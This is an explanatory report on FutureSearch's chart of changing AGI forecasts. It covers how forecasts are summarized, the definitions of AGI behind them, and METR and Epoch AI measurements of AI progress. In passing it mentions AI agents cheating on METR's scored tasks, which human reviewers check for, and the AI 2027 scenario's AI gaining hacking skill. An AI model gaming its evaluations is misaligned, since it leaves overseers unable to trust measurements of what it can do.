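# FutureSearch's compilation of changing AGI forecasts

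## What FutureSearch published, and the terms needed to read it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of mental work that people do. Many researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published forecasts of when it will arrive, and some have published several as they changed their minds. In April 2026 Dan Schwarz, chief executive of the forecasting company FutureSearch, gathered fifteen such series of forecasts into one animated chart. The chart appears in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a post of a few hundred words. Thirteen of the series come from named people, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The other two come from users of the public forecasting site Metaculus and from FutureSearch's own forecasters.

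Schwarz founded FutureSearch in 2023 with Lawrence Phillips, after working as chief technology officer of Metaculus and, earlier, building a prediction market that Google still runs for its staff. The company sells AI agents that research a question on the web and put a probability on the answer. According to its price list, customers get $20 of free credit and then pay $20 or $99 a month. In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked the product how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, and that the answer took five minutes and cost $8. A human superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments) estimated 5 to 10% for the same question.

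The company tests its agents on questions whose answers are already known. According to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, the current test set has 1,907 questions, and the agents must work from a frozen copy of the internet so that they cannot look up what happened. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander judged that specialized AI forecasters, including FutureSearch's, now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions such as elections.

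That record lends the chart only limited authority. The chart's dates are people's published opinions, and Schwarz said on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that the site frontpage copied, that he drew the chart in a few hours with Anthropic's coding agent. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AGI. Astral Codex Ten points out that there is much less data on how forecasting systems handle long-range and strange events, and that AI specialists have done better than superforecasters at predicting AI in the past. Schwarz also said in an interview, The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that he has confidentiality agreements with a few of the leading AI companies. These probably matter little here, since the forecasters had already made their dates public.

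### When it appeared

Schwarz published two very similar versions of the chart in mid-April 2026, one on the discussion forum LessWrong and one on FutureSearch's blog. The blog version refers to a piece he wrote "last week", FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, which mentions the April preview of Anthropic's Mythos model as that week's news. A mirror of LessWrong had stored a copy of the LessWrong version, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, by 29 April. FutureSearch's chief of staff, McKenna Meyer, posted the blog version to Hacker News on 28 May. People often date the chart to June because the Japanese news site Gigazine reported on it on 7 June.

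Schwarz wrote in the LessWrong version that it would stay unchanged, but that he planned to update the blog version as people made new forecasts. On 17 June the blog version still ended at April 2026, and there is no sign of an update since. Anyone who opens the chart today therefore sees forecasts as they stood that month, without the large revisions of November 2026.

### The scenario behind the chart

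The piece from "last week" reviewed *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems grow from unreliable assistants into something far beyond human ability. The decisive period, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, takes up 2027, according to a later summary in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The story then splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a leading tournament record. Their team, the AI Futures Project, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They presented the scenario as their best guess but said it was one of many possible futures.

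Schwarz and four colleagues contributed to the work by studying the team's forecasting models and building their own versions. These gave later dates because the five expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow the companies down. When Schwarz went back to the scenario a year later, some of the matches with real events unnerved him. For example, an AI in the story becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic had just reported the same thing about Mythos. Schwarz admitted that a story is hard to score for accuracy, but FutureSearch still moved its date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers from 2032 to 2031.

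The review also traced how the scenario's forecasters had changed their own dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic had all moved theirs later during 2025, as Schwarz had noted that October. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Schwarz made the chart to see whether other forecasters had shifted in the same way. He followed individuals because an average can move when different people answer, even if nobody has changed their mind.

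The reversal caught others unprepared. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, had set out early in 2026 to explain why forecasts of AGI kept getting later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called that explanation perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

### Median, most likely year and interval

A forecast of AGI is rarely a single date. Forecasters spread their belief over many years and then report one or two numbers from the spread, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing those numbers up. Suppose that someone, at the start of 2025, believes the following (the figures are invented):

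| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 15% | 25% |
| 2028 | 11% | 36% |
| 2029 | 8% | 44% |
| 2030 | 6% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 20% (2% a year) | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | |

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Here it is the end of 2030, where the last column reaches 50%. The 80% interval is the range of dates that has an 80% chance of containing the event, usually with 10% left over on each side. Here it runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2045, which is nineteen years, and a width like that is not unusual for this subject. The most likely year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2027, because no other single year has as much as 15%. (An ordinary average is no use here.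 This forecaster gives some chance to "never", and one cannot average "never" with a list of dates.)

So the same person can truthfully say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "my median is the end of 2030" without changing their forecast. They also think there is a 75% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. The median is later than the most likely year because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then trails off over decades.

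The title of *AI 2027* has misled many readers in this way. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives their median years for AGI at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Another post on the team's blog, from June 2025, which Schwarz quoted in his October piece, gave a median of roughly 2032 but still a 15 to 20% chance that AGI would come by 2027.

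Several newspapers missed the distinction. When the team released a new forecasting model that winter, The Guardian, The Independent and others compared its output with the old most likely year, and The Washington Post made a similar comparison with Kokotajlo's new median. AI Futures Project objected that these comparisons used two different measures. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027, the old most likely year, overstates the change by a year.

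### What counts as AGI

The chart defines AGI as the point when "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans." "Purely cognitive" excludes plumbing, nursing and other work that needs a body. On a plain reading, "automatable" means that AI could do the work, even if employers still have people doing it. The blog post's title asks about "all" cognitive labor, which is a stricter standard than "most", but the definition is the one to use when reading the chart.

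Readers on Hacker News criticized two words in the definition. One reader asked whether "most" refers to working hours, tasks, economic value or kinds of job. If a company dismisses 60% of its programmers, AI has taken over most of its programming payroll, yet every kind of programming job may still exist. The complaint is fair because the definition doesn't specify which measure to use, so two forecasters who expect the same events could still give different years.

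The other complaint was that a machine that can do everything people do should count as AGI even if it is expensive. Schwarz replied, in the thread that frontpage copied, that an AI costing $1 million a day to match one smart person would be a huge event, but its effects would differ from those of a cheap one. He had taken the cost requirement from *AI 2027*, which says a "superhuman coder" must be cheap enough for a company to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The requirement seems right for a chart about the automation of work, since employers have little reason to replace a person with something that costs more. But it makes the chart's AGI partly an economic milestone, and a forecaster who thinks only about ability would tend to give an earlier date.

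Few of the fifteen forecasters used Schwarz's wording. He included anyone whose definition seemed close enough, and FutureSearch concedes that for some of them this is "a bit of a stretch". Differences in definition can shift a forecast by years. In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, by which he meant AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In January 2026, it was early 2032 for a similar coding milestone and January 2035 for AGI. A chart could use either of the January 2026 forecasts as his view for that month, and the two are three years apart with no change in his beliefs. Adding a fixed number of years to every coding forecast would not fix this, because the gap between Lifland's two dates grew from one year to three in nine months.

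In a more recent case from the same team, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive during 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, uses that term for AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Whoever gave 35% has a median of 2027 or earlier for the first milestone and 2028 or later for the second, and a headline writer could pick either date.

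Most of the forecasts in the chart moved earlier between 2023 and the start of 2025. During 2025 many moved later, and FutureSearch found only one, by the writer Benjamin Todd, that moved earlier. Every forecaster who revised between January and April 2026, including Schwarz, moved to an earlier date. The usual summary of the chart, that experts have moved their AGI forecasts earlier, leaves out the 2025 shift to later dates.

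## How the chart was made and what it shows

Schwarz included only forecasters who had published at least two forecasts, gave specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, and used a definition of AGI similar to his. These rules suit a chart about changes of mind, but they exclude most of the famous people in AI. The blog version says that such people rarely make specific predictions and rarely revise the ones they make. Schwarz did not see this as much of a loss, because he thinks the remaining forecasters have the best track records. Those records can only cover nearer questions, such as how AI systems will score on tests, since nobody yet has a record of predicting AGI itself.

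The table lists the fifteen entries in the chart's order, with the moves that Schwarz mentions in his text. A dash means he doesn't mention which direction the forecast moved, though it may still have moved.

| Entry | Who they are | Moves that Schwarz mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Later in 2025 |
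| Nikola Jurkovic | Contributor to the *AI 2027* forecasts | Later in 2025 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit | – |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | – |
| FutureSearch | The company's own forecasters | Earlier in 2026 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | – |
| Eli Lifland | AI Futures Project | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist and Turing Award winner | – |
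| Benjamin Todd | Writer, co-founder of 80,000 Hours | Earlier in 2025 |
| Ajeya Cotra | AI forecaster, formerly at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy | – |
| Peter Wildeford | Forecaster with a top tournament record | Later in 2025 |
| Metaculus | Users of the forecasting site | Later in 2025 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Co-founder of the AI company Mechanize | An exception to the general move earlier before 2025 |
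| Ege Erdil | Co-founder of Mechanize | – |

Schwarz picked the fifteen people by hand from those whose repeated forecasts he had noticed, so he may have missed others. The rules for inclusion also bias the sample, because people who think AGI is centuries away, or that the idea is confused, have little reason to publish two dated forecasts with error bars.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is notably absent from the chart. In October 2025 he described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than what one hears at an AI party in San Francisco. Schwarz quoted the remark that month in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) and praised it as a middle position between the doomers and the skeptics. Because the chart has only fifteen entries, adding a few more people with Karpathy's outlook would visibly change where opinion appears to lie, though not necessarily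 which way it appears to have moved.

### From published statements to points on a chart

The chart shows each forecaster's median date as an icon and their 80% interval as a bar, on an axis from 2026 to 2046. The animation steps through four dates: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025, and April 2026. Fitting forecasts from interviews, tweets and blog posts into this format required three kinds of adjustment, and Schwarz apologizes to the forecasters for each.

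He first rounded the dates of the forecasts. A forecast from August 2025 became "late 2025", and so did some from January 2026. This makes the animation much easier to follow, but a person's forecast can change a lot within one period. Kokotajlo said in August 2025 that his median had moved from 2028 to 2029. By the turn of the year, it was December 2030 for AGI and late 2029 for the automation of coding. Any of these dates could be the one behind his single late-2025 icon, and they span nearly two years.

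The four dates are also unevenly spaced. The first step covers at least a year, and longer if the starting forecast came before the end of 2023. The last step covers only three months for a forecaster who spoke in January and again in April 2026, so an icon that moves the same distance in both steps moved much faster in the last one. The rules require only two forecasts, but the chart has four positions, so some positions must repeat an older forecast or stay empty. If an icon doesn't move, the forecaster may have reconsidered and kept the same date, or may have published nothing new.

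Forecasts given as a number of years from now add a further complication. Jurkovic reported in July 2025 that his median had gone from about three years to about four. Three years from early 2025 is early 2028, and four years from July 2025 is mid-2029, so his expected wait grew by one year but his forecast date moved about a year and a half later. Someone who says "ten years away" every January will move steadily to the right on a chart like this one without feeling that they have changed their mind.

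The second adjustment converted the forecasters' uncertainty ranges, which were of quite different kinds, into 80% intervals. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Schwarz says he had "to really guess or extrapolate" to do this, and he gives no formula. How much the guess matters depends on the statement. Bengio, for example, gave a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023, with 95% confidence and no median.

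If Bengio's uncertainty follows a bell curve, symmetrical in years, his median is the midpoint of 12.5 years, around 2035, and his 80% interval runs from about 2031 to 2040. But one could equally treat 5 and 20 years as equally far from 10, since each differs from it by a factor of two. His median is then 10 years, or 2033, and the interval runs from about 2029 to 2039. Both assumptions are reasonable, and they put his icon more than two years apart. The stated confidence matters even more. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who is not on the chart, gave the same range of 5 to 20 years with only 50% confidence. On the second assumption, his 80% interval would run from about 3 to about 37 years.

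So the bars are best read as a rough indication of how sure each forecaster was. The medians are more reliable where a forecaster stated one outright, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

The third adjustment was to read definitions of AGI generously. Schwarz says it is "very debatable" whether a superhuman coder, which only has to beat people at coding, counts as AGI in the same sense as automating 99% of remote work. He also says that people change their definitions from one forecast to the next. This is the most serious of the three problems, because a change in definition can make a forecast look revised when it wasn't, or hide a real revision.

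### Earlier, later, earlier

In the first phase, up to early 2025, most of the icons move to earlier dates, some by more than a decade. Jurkovic goes from about 2041 to about 2028, and Lifland from the mid-2040s to about 2031. The 2028 and 2031 figures agree with what the two men were saying in 2025. Schwarz names Besiroglu as an exception and implies that there were others.

In 2025 the forecasts of the Metaculus community, Amodei, Wildeford, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic moved later, while Todd's moved earlier. It is unclear from the text whether the other eight of the fifteen forecasts also moved later or stayed the same.

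Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, but Schwarz does not say how many people revised. He names only Kokotajlo, Lifland and himself.

A forecaster's direction in one phase can differ from their net change since 2023, and viewers of an animation can easily confuse the two. Lifland's first move was earlier by more than ten years, far larger than his later moves, so his net change is strongly earlier even though he moved later during 2025. His date for the automation of coding moved later by about two years in 2025 and then earlier by roughly a year and a half, so by April 2026 it was about where it had been a year before.

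Kokotajlo's forecasts do not suggest that he expected AGI sooner in 2026 than he had in 2023, though the comparison is loose because the milestones differ. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Erdil, he gave a median of four years, or about 2027, for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. His median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and in April 2026 he expected the automation of coding alone in mid-2028. Someone who heard only that he "moved earlier in 2026" would probably think he expected AGI sooner than he had in 2023.

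### The three "eras"

As one way to characterize the pattern, Schwarz associated each phase with one or more AI companies. Forecasts moved earlier in the "OpenAI/ChatGPT era" of 2023 and 2024, later in the "xAI, Meta, and Gemini era" of 2025, and earlier again in the "Anthropic era" of 2026. He left readers to decide what to make of this.

When Meyer posted the blog version to Hacker News, she first titled it "AGI timelines shift with whichever lab is dominant". She changed the title after a reader objected that it was neither the piece's title nor its point and Schwarz agreed, according to the copy of the thread on frontpage. Another reader accepted the chart's labels for the ChatGPT and Anthropic eras but wrote that there "never was an xAI, Meta, and Gemini era."

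That reader has a point if an era means a period of dominance, but Schwarz may have meant something else. In his October 2025 post, he had asked which of the big AI companies were using AI to speed up their own research. He thought Anthropic was doing so heavily. He described xAI as focused on the social network X's recommendation algorithm and "sexy companions", Meta on companions and advertising, and OpenAI as drifting towards consumer products. On this reading, 2025 was the year when much of the industry seemed to be working on something other than automating AI research, which is a decent reason to expect AGI later.

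The forecasters gave other reasons, however. Kokotajlo attributed his 2025 revision to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected, and Jurkovic pointed to a single research result. The Anthropic label has better support. AI Futures Project cited the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the reason Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how capable AI must be to automate coding, though the same update also drew on new measurements of Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The labels are useful reminders of what was in the news, but the chart has no data that could test whether that news caused the forecasts to change.

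### Why he followed individuals

A simple example illustrates Schwarz's worry about averages. If five forecasters say 2030 and five say 2050, their average is 2040. If two of the second group lose interest and stop answering, the average of the remaining eight is halfway through 2037. A journalist could then report that experts expect AGI more than two years sooner, even though none of them has changed their forecast.

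Following named people removes this problem, and it is the best idea in the design. Two of the fifteen entries don't benefit from it. Metaculus is a crowd whose members come and go, which is what Schwarz was worried about. FutureSearch is a small group, and it is unclear whose forecast its entry records. In October 2025 Schwarz wrote that his own view was probably closer to the San Francisco party's than to the company's median. In April 2026 he counted himself among the people who had revised and moved what he called "my forecast" from 2032 to 2031, but 2032 was the company's figure. Either his view had converged with the company's by then, or the entry switches from the group's forecast to his own.

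Following individuals also has drawbacks. Members of a panel all answer the same question with the same wording, which Schwarz concedes is a big advantage of Metaculus and of the yearly surveys run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Individuals choose their own questions and when to publish, and they are more likely to write when a new model surprises them than when their views haven't changed. "Everyone who revised moved earlier" could therefore be true in a quarter when most people's forecasts had barely changed. AI Futures Project has partly addressed this by planning to publish updates every quarter, whatever the news.

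### How independent the forecasters are

The chart's fifteen entries are not all independent, because several of the forecasters had worked on the same forecasts. Five entries are connected to one team, AI Futures Project. A comment on Astral Codex Ten lists Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen as members, Jurkovic contributed to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, and FutureSearch adapted the team's models to make its own forecasts. Besiroglu and Erdil, whose forecasts are at the late end, founded a company together.

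All three revisions that Schwarz names for early 2026 come from this *AI 2027* group and draw on much of the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time a human would need for them. In its companion post on the anniversary of *AI 2027*, FutureSearch says that both the AI Futures team and its own forecasters had relied heavily on this measure. When METR's figures began to rise faster, everyone who relied on them had the same reason to move their forecasts earlier. Even three independent forecasters, each as likely to move later as earlier, would all move earlier one time in eight, and three who rely on the same data will do so more often.

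The revisions may still be right, since people who look at the same good evidence should revise their forecasts in the same direction. These forecasters also weren't copying each other's answers. In April 2025 FutureSearch expected a superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the others did, and a year later it moved its forecast by one year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs by about one and a half. But an error in METR's measure would affect all of their forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests.

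### When the milestone changes under the line

In a smaller chart in the companion post, the lines for Kokotajlo and Lifland appear to start with one milestone and end with another. The chart plots medians for the superhuman coder, which FutureSearch says it uses "as a proxy for AGI", at three dates between April 2025 and April 2026. But one of its stated sources, the AI Futures update of April 2026, gives dates for an "automated coder", the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company might make that choice while its best engineers still beat the AI at some tasks, so the automated coder could arrive before the superhuman coder.

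Jurkovic's figures in the same post have a similar problem. FutureSearch gives his median for a superhuman coder as 2028 and, in the same sentence, says he moved from a three-year to a four-year median. The four-year median was for AI that can automate more than 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2022. Schwarz had been more cautious six months earlier, when he wrote that his quotations from the *AI 2027* forecasters were "cherrypicked" and that it was not completely clear which outcome they referred to.

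Mixing milestones can also hide a real change. Lifland's median for AGI moved from roughly 2032 in June 2025 to 2035 the following January. His January median for the automation of coding was early 2032, so a line from the June AGI forecast to the January coding forecast would be flat.

Amodei's entry may have the same problem at its start. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem "like a generally well educated human", even after an hour of conversation. Commenters on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* later argued about whether this meant the far more capable AI he has talked about since. It is a weaker condition than Schwarz's, because many people who can converse well for an hour could not do most of the world's office work. If the chart takes Amodei's first position from this remark, his line starts too early, and some of its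 later movement reflects a change in what he was predicting, not in when he expected it.

The Metaculus wording at least stays fixed, but it is not Schwarz's. He told Hacker News readers that the site's big AGI question depends on the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and that people had argued about this since at least 2020.

Cotra, a forecaster herself, has complained about the general problem. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence at the start of 2026, she rejected the policy writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically AGI, and asked for clearer milestones. If informed people can disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, forecasts that differ by a year or two may reflect only different definitions of AGI.

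Differences in how forecasters define the milestone matter more for small moves than for large ones. In Lifland's case, changing the milestone can shift a date by one to three years. His first move on the chart was over ten years and Jurkovic's was about thirteen, which is more than any plausible mismatch of definitions would produce. Most of the moves in 2025 and 2026 are a year or two, about the same size as the possible error. For those years the chart is a useful index of who moved, but the evidence for the movement has to come from forecasters' own comparisons of their old and new dates for one milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland made such comparisons in both years, so the reversal is well supported for them.

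### Differences the chart cannot display

Some forecasts on the chart depend on assumptions that others don't make. AI Futures Project later stated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. FutureSearch's dates allow for commercial distractions and government intervention. If the condition already applied in April, then part of the gap between Kokotajlo's icon and FutureSearch's comes from slowdowns that only FutureSearch counts, rather than from disagreement about the technology.

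Forecasters can also differ in how they read the same progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* uses Lifland and Erdil as its example. Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away, and the article says a crucial difference between him and Lifland is how much they think standard tests reveal about progress towards AGI. A run of record test scores should therefore move Lifland's date more than Erdil's, and a forecaster whose icon stays at the late end of the chart may still have been following AI progress.

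The chart also may not show Erdil's actual forecast, because its axis stops at 2046. In the 2023 discussion, Cotra's median for the automation of remote jobs was 13 years away and Erdil's was 40, or about 2063. If Schwarz used that figure, Erdil's median could have moved ten years in either direction and still been off the chart. One Hacker News reader took the chart to mean that top researchers expect AI to automate all cognitive labor "by 2045 at the latest". No forecaster on the chart had said that, and even the late end of an 80% interval usually leaves some chance of a later date.

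## Measurements of AI progress that moved the forecasts

The forecasters who moved earlier at the start of 2026 relied heavily on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. That November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. It moved many people's dates earlier again, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

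### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed to check the task.

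An AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it work step by step) then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and human reviewers examine those that look like cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. It gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t, and one can write it as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so (t/h)^b equals 1/4. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours. If b is 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If b is 0.5, meaning success falls more gently, it is 7.5 minutes.

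The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up.

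### The trend and the latest values

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growing about 3.3-fold each year. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had also seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump, to a horizon of eight hours by that August, but it hadn't happened. Disappointments like this help explain why several forecasts moved later in a year when the trend was faster than before.

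METR revised its method in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. METR (2026) found the same doubling time as before, 196 days, for the whole period since GPT-2, but its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, raising the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The faster figure came from measuring existing models on a better set of tasks, so part of what forecasters learned that winter was about progress that had already happened.

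New models then raised the horizon quickly. Under the revised method, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

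These last two values are very imprecise. The 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, so one couldn't be confident from this measure alone which model was better. The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks are around 16 hours long. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR (2026) had already called the revised set "nearly saturated" in February, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it, and METR now warns on its own page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

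In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse where the work required judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Jurkovic contributed to this update, so two of the people on Schwarz's chart have worked for METR, which produces the chart's most influential measurements.

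### How far to trust the horizon

METR's tasks are mostly about software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but starting from very different levels. Task lengths are based on how long someone new to the project would take. An employee who knows the code could often finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't represent a full day of an experienced employee's work.

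Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than shorter ones. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Forecasts that extend the trend in a straight line rely partly on early growth that was easier to achieve.

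The trend is still more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected, because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

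### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

By early 2026, the question was whether progress had sped up or only continued along an exponential path. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

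To put mathematics tests of different difficulty on a common scale, Epoch AI gave each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a. It treated the chance of a correct answer as an S-shaped function of a(θ − b). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time. Fitting all these numbers together lets researchers compare models that took different tests.

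Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line. Others were separate lines for "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and earlier models, a line with one bend, and several curves that keep getting steeper. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data it hadn't used to fit them. It fitted each curve to data from early AI models, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also checked whether the best-scoring curve changed when it left out small parts of the data.

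Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the two separate lines predicted those best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Companies haven't focused on this setting in training. Epoch AI could easily have missed a change on WeirdML, though, because it had only about a year of earlier data.

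The acceleration began in 2024, well before the forecast revisions of 2026. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% on its own index from April 2024 and by 40% on METR's horizon from that October. A model made of two straight lines assumes that the pace changed once and then held steady. Some models in which progress keeps accelerating predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of model hardly affects predictions for next year but greatly affects a forecast that runs to 2035. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results.

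Revenue is another possible measure, since customers pay for all kinds of work. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold throughout, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth sped up. Schwarz's objection to averages of forecasts also applies here.

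### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

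METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the estimates as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
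| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

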